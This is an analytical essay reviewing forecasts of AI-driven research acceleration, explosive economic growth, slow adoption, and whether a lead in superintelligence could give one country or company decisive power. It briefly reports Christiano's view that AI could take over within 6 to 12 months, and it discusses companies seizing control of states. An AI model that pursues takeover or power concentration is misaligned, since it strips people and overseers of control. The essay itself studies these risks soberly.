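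The average experiment can also be worth less as output grows. When experiments take less effort to write, researchers try ideas they would once have rejected as unpromising. A programmer might count ten experiments as ten times the output, though they would have run the best one anyway.

A reasonable reply, made in the comments on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, a LessWrong post about an earlier Anthropic survey, is that a company can move people and money to whichever step is now slowest. It can also do more of the work that AI speeds up and get a larger improvement from each new model. The 45% in the example is therefore not fixed, though companies may not be able to reorganize as quickly as AI changes.

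We still lack a measure of how much of the actual progress comes from AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish, among other things, the share of technical advances that AI produces. This would be harder to measure than lines of code, because someone has to decide which changes were advances and who deserves the credit. But it would be much better evidence of whether the loop is getting close to the 15% threshold.

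### What forecasters are predicting

Forecasters attach their dates to different milestones. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, uses three of them:

- An automated coder is good enough that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do all parts of AI research.
- A top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

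AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, gave median forecasts for automated coders. The group updated its forecasts in November after METR's report on Anthropic, and Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Quickly, There's No Time* on thezvi.

Clark's milestone is an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) about AGI, which it defines as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In a pilot survey, METR asked both kinds of forecaster about a threefold acceleration of AI progress.

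| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 | Not spelled out |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2030 | Not spelled out |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026, quoted on thezvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
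| AI Futures Project, November 2026, quoted on thezvi | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Clark, 2026 | AI that could build its successor alone | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
| METR's pilot survey | Threefold acceleration by 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI | Median of 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100 |

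OpenAI's March 2028 date doesn't belong in the table because it is a company's target without a probability. OpenAI's automated researcher would also work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet the target without reaching Clark's milestone.

### How a trend becomes a date

The AI Futures Project used to base its forecasts mainly on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need. In April, Kokotajlo cut his median requirement from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That moved his forecast earlier without any change in the time horizon trend.

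In August the group gave most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version of the method assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months for the part above 1, and an automated coder at an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

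His rough lower bound for the present uplift was 1.04. Starting from that value would delay the date by 23 months, to about April 2030. Anthropic's surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to about November 2027. So the same simple model gives dates more than two years apart, depending on how much its user trusts programmers' self-reports.

The full model is more complicated. In August the group added the time it takes to train each new AI model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. It also began to state that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, some of the forecasters had assumed this and others had not thought much about it.

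Anthropic's index of research that Claude leads rose from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from the index and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on the curve fitted to these two figures. A straight line reaches 51% in February 2027 and 100% a year later, while an S-curve is already above 90% in February 2027. Neither curve allows for the possibility that the last tasks are much harder than the first.

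### Why the November forecasts moved so far

In August the AI Futures Project judged that the world was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. The group therefore now considered its original schedule a little too fast. In November it concluded that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had put the chance of such a large acceleration at only about 4%.

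Lifland moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The group says METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, so its new forecasts are not independent support for that report. If the acceleration is actually closer to 1.3-fold than 2-fold, much of the reason for moving the dates is gone.

Mowshowitz thinks the shift towards earlier dates is broadly right but came months late, because the companies' own statements should already have changed people's minds. He worries that some people now go too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He reports that Christiano, whose 2018 essay favoured a slow takeoff, now predicts very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

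Forecasts of such fast progress are not very stable. A commenter on a forum copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a median of early 2031 for full automation of AI research, then shifted towards slightly later dates and admitted that these views kept changing with more thought.

### What the disagreement is about

The forecasts differ partly because they define their milestones differently. An automated coder could arrive years before an AI that chooses good research questions, and Clark's milestone requires only that a system be able to build its successor, whether or not any company lets it. But definitions don't explain the largest gap in the table. TED-AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI are both very demanding standards for mental work, yet the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a substantial chance of arriving before 2028, while the institute's median expert expects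 AGI in 2050.

The gap is partly due to the institute running its survey months before METR's report. Its question also allows for regulation, war or a decision to slow down, which the AI Futures Project sets aside. The rest of the gap comes mostly from how much weight people give to recent trends. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But superforecasters have good reason to be wary of extending a short trend, and most of the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check.

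In METR's pilot survey, experts gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029. METR now thinks that one company may already have doubled its pace. That should raise the probability of a threefold acceleration, but one company's pace on well-specified tasks doesn't show how fast AI as a whole is progressing.

People who work at AI companies may also have different expectations from those who don't. Twenty-five leading researchers from AI companies and universities gave interviews in August and September 2025 about automated AI research. They largely agreed that AI would gradually turn from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would happen after that. The university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company staff have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but they also have money and reputations that depend on fast progress.

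The deepest disagreement is about whether AI can automate research before it can produce original ideas. Clark thinks it can, although he doesn't believe AI can invent radical new ideas yet. He acknowledges evidence against his own optimism. When mathematicians tried a Gemini model on about 700 of Paul Erdős's open problems, for instance, they got 13 solutions and thought only one was interesting. But he argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling up a system, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well. If so, an AI without much creativity could still improve itself, though more slowly.

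The shadow evaluations are a problem for this view, because the research failed even though the engineering was done. But the AI Futures Project's August update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, on tasks with checkable answers. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, took this as a reason to expect automation sooner. He also worried that AI's poor judgment or failure to pursue what its users want might hold back progress, and he lowered his model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60% to allow for problems the model had left out.

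## How different could the world be after such a decade?

Even if the faster forecasts are right, AI changes the world only when it affects something outside the companies that build it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, unless people agree to slow it down.

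### A century of progress in ten years

To give a sense of scale, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. On that timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific would happen in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. Physicists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Penicillin, the contraceptive pill, the computer and the internet would all arrive before 1935.

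The world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to contribute as much. If recent trends continue, they expect it to grow about 25-fold a year, because models become about ten times more efficient to run and the stock of chips for running them grows 2.5-fold. If AI and humans contributed equally at the start of a year, total effort would be about 13 times as large by the end of it.

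Progress would rise much less than effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same kind of equation as the one for the software loop, but apply it to technology in general:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, measured by how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, and E is research effort. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, values based on data for the American economy, the ratio λ/β is only about 0.31. That is far below most estimates for software, so technology in general can't accelerate itself in the way software might. To accelerate, it needs a large and growing supply of research effort from AI.

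When research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 0.31 times that, or 1.25% a year. For progress to be ten times as fast, effort first has to jump about 21.5-fold and then grow by 40% a year, because new ideas get harder to find. Over a decade, effort would grow about 620-fold in total. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and there is no software feedback loop, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or by a factor of about ten million over the decade. Their equation implies that this would bring more than 300 years of progress.

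At 1.25% a year, a century of progress multiplies A by about 3.5. The claim therefore means that the same workers and machines could produce about 3.5 times as much after ten years, partly by making things that don't exist today.

The weak point is that the equation was fitted to the period from 1930 to 2020, when research effort grew about 20-fold, and nobody knows whether it still holds when effort grows ten-million-fold. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse test an alternative in which progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast, and they concede that the case is no longer clear, especially since this version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress would also reach that speed only at the end of the decade. If effort grew by the same percentage each year, progress would average about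 seven times its current speed, giving 70 years of progress in the decade rather than 100.

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that take time. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a century of progress would require ten times as much thinking as their equation implies, which is still far less than they expect AI to supply. They argue that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the best possible experiments, and could replace other experiments with simulations. These are good reasons to expect some acceleration, but the factor of ten is a guess.

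### Medicine, and the part that nobody can hurry

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and drug development to lag because its experiments are slow and expensive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is much more optimistic about biology. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* lists the advances he hopes for, including treatments for nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and an end to most cancers.

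Amodei points out that a small number of researchers make most of the major discoveries, often several each. He takes this as a sign that progress depends on skill, which AI could supply in large amounts. But successful scientists also attract more money and better laboratories, so their record may partly reflect those advantages. Amodei himself is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into a single year.

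Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks applies strongly to medicine, where one slow step can hold up everything else. Suppose a research project takes ten years, and one of those years is spent waiting to see how patients do, which nobody can shorten. If AI makes the other nine years of work a hundred times faster, that work takes about 33 days. The whole project still takes 1.09 years, so it is only about nine times as fast.

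A tenfold speed-up, as in the century-in-a-decade claim, leaves very little room for steps that can't be sped up. Even if AI makes everything else a hundred times faster, those steps can account for at most about 9% of the original time.

This arithmetic applies to a single project, but a field can run many at once. If AI produced twenty times as many good drug candidates and hospitals tested them side by side, doctors could get many more new drugs each year even if every trial took as long as before. That would require more patients, more staff and more factories for trial drugs. Running trials in parallel also wouldn't help when each experiment depends on the previous result. Testing a treatment meant to slow ageing, for example, might take decades. Genewein and colleagues caution that even a superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing.

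### How AI could speed up economic growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. The table shows how large world output would be after a decade of growth at 2%, 10% and 30% a year, starting from $120 trillion.

| Growth per year | Output doubles every | Output after ten years | World output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2x | $146 trillion |
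| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6x | $311 trillion |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14x | $1,650 trillion |

Tom Davidson set the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30% in a 2021 report, according to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which reviews the arguments for and against such growth. The review finds that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth if AI can replace people in most or all work.

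An economy can build machines much faster than it can raise and train people. At present, extra machines are of little use without people to work with them. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explains that if the elasticity between machines and labour is 1 or less, an economy can't keep growing just by accumulating machines. It also needs technology that makes workers more productive. If the elasticity is above 1, machines can replace the missing workers, and accumulation alone can sustain growth.

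Suppose machines can do all work, machines worth $2.50 produce $1 of output a year, and 5% of them wear out annually. If their owners reinvest a fifth of the output, they add 8% to the stock of machines each year and lose 5%. The economy then grows by 3% a year without new workers or inventions, which is no faster than today. If the owners reinvest half the output, growth rises to 15%. If better AI also doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 35%. Full automation makes explosive growth possible in this example, but it still requires huge reinvestment or much better machines.

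MacAskill and Moorhouse expect both, and call the result an "industrial explosion". Robots would mine materials, build factories and power stations, and make more robots. In the web edition of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. But they think controlling the robots is mainly a software problem, which better AI would help solve, and they expect mass production to make the robots cheaper.

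*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the economic models and finds that the effect on growth depends heavily on what AI automates. Fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically in a wide range of models. Automating research would speed up that transformation but might not be enough to cause it. An intelligence explosion in software could therefore leave most of the economy growing at an ordinary rate for some time. The paper also finds that wages could rise or fall, because workers would get a much smaller share of a much larger output.

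Partial automation might be enough for explosive growth if the feedback loops in different industries reinforce each other. In a simple simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and output still heads to infinity within six years. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the simulation illustrates how strong the combined feedback might be and is not a forecast.

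The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much, which 30% annual growth would require after 13 years. Growth might shift towards things that use fewer materials, and new technology might open up other resources, but both would have to happen very quickly. The essay still predicts an intelligence explosion and rapid scientific progress, so it disputes how much output could grow, not whether the world will change.

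### Why weak links matter so much

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and may well accelerate growth, but he expects these effects to take a long time. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet made no lasting change to the 2% growth trend. Desktop computers today have 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but their owners' productivity has not risen in proportion.

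Jones explains this with "weak links". Production takes many steps that depend on each other, so the slowest or least reliable step limits the whole. A failed rubber seal, for instance, destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, however good its other parts were.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what would happen if machines did some of the economy's tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of the economy, total output is multiplied by

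(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below 1, plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3. The table adds some larger shares, and results for a σ of 0.5.

| Share of the economy that machines do infinitely well | Output if σ is 0.3 | Output if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the size of software) | 1.01x | 1.02x |
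| 33% (half of all labour, standing in for mental work) | 1.19x | 1.5x |
| 90% | 2.7x | 10x |
| 95% | 3.6x | 20x |
| 99% | 7.2x | 100x |

Free and unlimited software would raise output by only 1% or 2%. Even unlimited mental work would add only 19% if σ is 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's draft gives 18%). Most of the gain comes late, as machines take over the last few tasks. This is a good reason not to expect an economic explosion as soon as AI can do all desk work.

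But the table still allows for a very different world. With machines doing 95% of the work, output rises 3.6-fold even if σ is 0.3, about as much as a century of ordinary technological progress would bring. If σ is 0.5, output rises 20-fold, and σ may well be higher over a decade than over a year, because companies have time to redesign their work around a scarce task and customers have time to switch to other products.

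Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might unfold when new ideas make more automation possible. In one version, machines across the private economy keep improving at their historical rate. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be on the old trend. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, which would nearly double incomes over the next decade. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

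The historical data behind these simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks each industry had automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which they call a "heroic measurement". From its answers, they estimate that machines in the private economy have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of task. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points.

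Other critics think the model leaves out what is new about AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that an economist could have built it ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but real companies would have a strong incentive to aim research at whatever was holding them back. The model also has no separate loop for AI that improves AI, and no digital workers that companies can add by buying more chips. These seem like real gaps, and filling them would probably make growth faster, but the essay has no model to show by how much.

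Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation may come sooner than Jones is willing to assume. It reports that the fastest of Jones and Tonetti's growth paths reaches 13% by that year, somewhat higher than in their March draft. Both sides accept that growth could accelerate a lot, but they differ mainly over how soon machines will be able to do the last tasks that still need people.

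Output also doesn't measure some of what people care about most. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) agrees with Jones about growth, but suggests that medical research could matter more than the extra income. If AI gave people several more decades of healthy life, the world would be very different even at 2% growth.

### AI as a normal technology

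In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better AI will change daily life as quickly as its developers expect. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

They separate three processes that run at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organizations adopt the products and change how they work. In slides about the essay, Narayanan uses coding as an example. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. People who make simple apps with it are early adopters, and in the last stage people would routinely have software made just for them.

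A model can do very well on a benchmark long before it is useful in a product, and a useful product can exist for years before most organizations have adapted to it. A model that does well on a law exam, for example, may still be too unreliable for a law firm to use on a client's case. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to trail capability by decades in areas where mistakes are dangerous, because institutions and regulators move slowly, often for good reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AGI is a milestone, since they see no level of capability at which AI would suddenly transform the world.

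One reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, posted on LessWrong in 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the reason for its popularity is not evidence of how fast AI will spread.

AI companies don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt their systems, so the software loop could go through many cycles while hospitals were still deciding what to buy. A century of progress in a decade would require research organizations to use AI, but it wouldn't require every office and school to change, at least at first. Research organizations are a small and technically skilled part of the economy.

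AI could also speed up adoption. Much of the delay in adopting earlier technologies came from human work such as rewriting software, retraining staff and redesigning procedures. Electric motors, for example, let factory owners rearrange their machines, but people had to plan the new layouts and retrain the workers. An AI system that could do a remote employee's whole job would need less of this work, because companies already know how to take on a new employee.

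These answers are strongest for mental work in private companies and weakest where the law requires a person to decide, or where customers want one. They also depend on AI becoming reliable enough to work without constant checking. Narayanan and Kapoor's picture fits today's systems fairly well, but we don't know whether it would fit much more capable ones.

### What the figures for 2026 show

On a US Census Bureau question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If that rise continued in a straight line, the share would reach 50% in a little under five years and about 82% in ten. A company that uses a chatbot for a few emails counts the same in this figure as one that has rebuilt itself around AI.

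Large companies are further ahead with AI agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of them, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that report any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). This is roughly what the weak-link argument predicts. If programmers code 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, releases rise by 30% when coding makes up about 36% of the work. The benefit to users may be less than 30%, since the study also found that downloads did not rise to match.

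AI's effect on jobs is small overall but may be large for some groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI may not be the whole cause, since employers can cut entry-level hiring for other reasons.

Jones suggests in his slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that employment as a whole has held up because when AI takes over some of a job's tasks, the remaining ones can become more valuable. He gives the example of radiologists, who do much more than read scans. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are more radiologists now, and they earn more. Wages fall when AI can do all of a job's tasks, which Jones expects for Uber drivers.

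Economists mostly have projections for growth in general. Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of jobs that AI is likely to affect by the fraction of tasks it could do in them and by the gain per task. He got about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year, according to the notes to the podcast episode *Will AI transform economic growth?*. Jones and Tonetti cite a reply by Aghion and Bunel, who changed some of the inputs and got 0.7 points. Over ten years, the lower estimate would make the economy less than 1% larger and the higher one about 7%. Acemoglu's estimate is seriously limited as a guide to 2036 because, as Anton Korinek objects in the same episode, it describes the AI of 2024.

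Official statistics might also miss the early gains. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the "productivity J-curve", an idea from Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. Companies first spend heavily on training, reorganization and new procedures, which statisticians mostly don't count as investment, so measured productivity looks disappointing at first and improves later. The flat profit figures are consistent with this, but they would look the same if AI agents weren't worth much yet.

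### One large step, a series of steps or a slow spread

The change could come as one large step, but only if AI got past nearly all the weak links within a year or two, including those in physical work. That would take capable robots, enough factories to build them in very large numbers, and governments willing to let them operate. This is less implausible than today's adoption figures suggest, because weak links can hold output down even as automation advances. If σ is 0.3, output rises only 2.7-fold while machines take over the first 90% of the economy, then another 2.7-fold as they take over the next 9%. Machines could take over that 9% quickly if the same advance in robotics solved many of the remaining problems at once.

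Genewein and colleagues think AI might bring a series of transformative changes rather than a single one. AI would keep improving after the first AGI, and each field would change once AI overcame the obstacles in that field. Mathematics and software would probably change first, since a computer can check much of the work. Drug development would follow as laboratories and trials expanded, and building or nursing might not change until robots improved. This scenario requires AI progress to continue past human level, as in OpenAI's argument, but it doesn't require self-accelerating AI or an economy without people. It also requires institutions that can absorb one change before the next arrives, and in a fast decade they might not have enough time.

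The change would spread slowly only if obstacles outside the laboratory remained even as AI became far more capable. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* lists some of them: companies have to redesign how they work, governments have to build expertise, and workers have to decide when to trust systems that keep changing. Chan and colleagues add that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if progress had to wait for experiments, regulators and supplies of specialized materials. AI would also have to remain poor at removing such obstacles, or people would have to stop it from removing them.

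Even if AI spreads slowly, it could make the world very different, though perhaps not within ten years. Jones expects AI to bring much more change between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

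## When would a lead in superintelligence become decisive?

OpenAI's second danger, an autocracy with a decisive lead, requires one country to have much better AI than its rivals for long enough to use it against them. Even very fast progress would not put one country in charge of the others if they all had equally good AI.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes Bostrom's 2014 definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which an actor has when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". By this definition, a leader can have a decisive strategic advantage without trying to dominate the world.

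A lead in superintelligence meets this definition only if the leader's AI is far ahead in something that matters for power, such as designing weapons or breaking into computers. The leader then has to turn that capability into force, wealth or influence before its rivals catch up or hit back.

People who warn about losing the AI race often don't explain how a lead would become decisive. In September Dario Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replied that Amodei had asserted this more than he had demonstrated it. Bauschard asked how a slightly better frontier model would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics would stop mattering.

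### What a four-month lead is worth

At the past decade's pace, effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a developer four months behind trails the leader by a factor of 10^(4/12), or about 2. This gap is about a tenth of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on the scale Davidson and colleagues use. It is hard to see how a lead that small could let anyone dominate the world.

Now suppose that AI takes over the leader's research and speeds it up tenfold, while the follower continues at the old pace. The follower needs four months to reach the level at which the leader sped up. In that time, the leader makes progress that would have taken 40 months at the old pace, so the gap grows to a factor of 10^(40/12), or about 2,000.

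| Initial lead | Gap if nobody speeds up | Gap if the leader goes 3 times as fast | Gap if the leader goes 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2x | 1.8x | 7x |
| 4 months | 2x | 10x | about 2,000x |
| 8 months | 5x | 100x | about 5 million x |
| 12 months | 10x | 1,000x | 10 billion x |

The result depends heavily on the leader speeding up all at once. By Chan and colleagues' figures, a tenfold speed-up takes about 17 months. If the follower accelerates the same way four months later, the leader's software at that point is only about 18 times as efficient as the follower's. That ratio grows to a few hundred over the next six weeks, but by then the equation's output is approaching infinity and is no longer believable.

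The example also assumes the follower doesn't speed up at all. If the follower's own AI made it five times as fast during those four months, the gap would be 100. It would be smaller still if the follower could copy some of the leader's work.

Even a 2,000-fold lead in effective compute may not be decisive. It is slightly larger than the jump from one GPT generation to the next, and a government that had GPT-4 while everyone else had GPT-3 could not have ruled the world with it. A jump from expert-level to superhuman AI might matter far more, especially in hacking or weapons research, but we can't infer how much more from effective compute.

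### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

A decisive lead seems less likely if takeoff is gradual. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrases the usual reasoning that other projects will always be only slightly less powerful and that coalitions will form to balance the front-runner.

He disagreed, arguing that for much of history, a country 30 years ahead of its rivals in technology might still have been unable to conquer them. Since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead has probably been enough. If faster progress shortens the lead that a conqueror needs, then in a takeoff 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough, and companies already have technological leads of that length.

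Kokotajlo later described a serious mistake he had found in this argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 100 ideas that nobody else knows, and its rivals need a year to discover that many. If everyone starts innovating ten times as fast, those 100 ideas keep the company ahead for only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, it would need 1,000 secret ideas.

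He compares the companies to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This happens if every company keeps all its ideas secret. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, most of its acceleration comes from something like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between them then grows slightly, but the follower needs much less time to cover it.

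Keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would therefore be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. Kokotajlo concluded that a strong force automatically works against a decisive lead whenever many groups contribute to progress.

The correction matters less if the acceleration happens inside one company. In the four-month example, the leader's own AI does the extra research, so it doesn't help the follower. Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive lead. Such a company would still give up revenue by keeping its innovations secret, and rivals that sold theirs could outspend it.

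A commenter on the review suggested that secrets might also leak more slowly relative to progress. Leaks depend partly on people, such as employees who change jobs or spies who infiltrate an organization, so AI might not speed up leaks as much as research. Kokotajlo agreed but wasn't sure this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

Kokotajlo's opponents often cite Christiano's work, so he was surprised to learn that Christiano thinks a major world power could well pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Christiano doubts that smaller actors, such as companies, could do the same. But a company might not have to defeat a state if it could gain control of one through lobbying or, as Kokotajlo puts it, "some skullduggery".

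### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also get a decisive lead by becoming much richer than everyone else. Suppose it starts with a quarter of world output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. After ten years, its output is 13.8 times as large, and everyone else's is 1.3 times as large. Its share of world output passes half in the fifth year, reaches about 77% after ten years, and reaches 90% after about 14.

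This would take much longer than four months, but the country wouldn't need to attack anyone or break any treaty. The hard part would be keeping the other countries' growth so low. If they copied enough of its technology to grow by 15% a year, the leading country's share after ten years would be about 53%. If they grew by 20% a year, it would be about 43%.

Forethought gives a reason why the gap in growth rates might widen by itself. Once machines can do all the work, an economy's growth rate might rise with its size. In the essay's simplest equation, output Y starts at Y₀ and follows

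Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k is a constant. An economy that starts out twice as large grows twice as fast and reaches the point where the equation breaks down in half the time. If no country traded or shared technology, the largest would leave all the others behind.

Trade changes this, because countries that trade freely behave more like a single economy. If the United States had a quarter of world output and cut itself off, the rest of the world could keep trading and outgrow it. So a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest on its own. Forethought thinks one could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

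No country can make everything it needs. Without the Dutch company ASML, for example, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the machines that print advanced chips. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would recover within two years. It could also threaten to cut off trade to get better terms.

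Forethought takes more seriously the objection that technology would spread. Companies compete to sell their products abroad, where buyers can reverse-engineer them. AI also needs factories and workers, and most of these are outside the United States. If American AI told workers in German factories how to build better robots, those robots and the factories that made the next generation would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales and make the country poorer in the short run. Forethought expects such an effort only from a bloc that wants to exclude authoritarian countries, as American export controls on chips already do to some extent, or from a small group that has seized power.

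A government might also hesitate to set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. This would worry a coalition more than a single country, whose government can stop its regions from breaking away.

Space could make a temporary economic lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that produced 90% of world output and claimed 90% of the energy in the solar system would keep its advantage even after others had caught up with its technology. But a country with 60% of output might get only 60% of the energy, unless the first to arrive could take much more than its share.

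A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the company could double its machines every month, it would overtake everyone else in nine months. With a doubling time of one year, which is Forethought's estimate for the period soon after AGI, it would need almost nine years. By then, a rival would probably have built equally good AI, and the company's own government would have had plenty of time to intervene. Forethought now considers faster doubling more plausible if a software explosion comes first.

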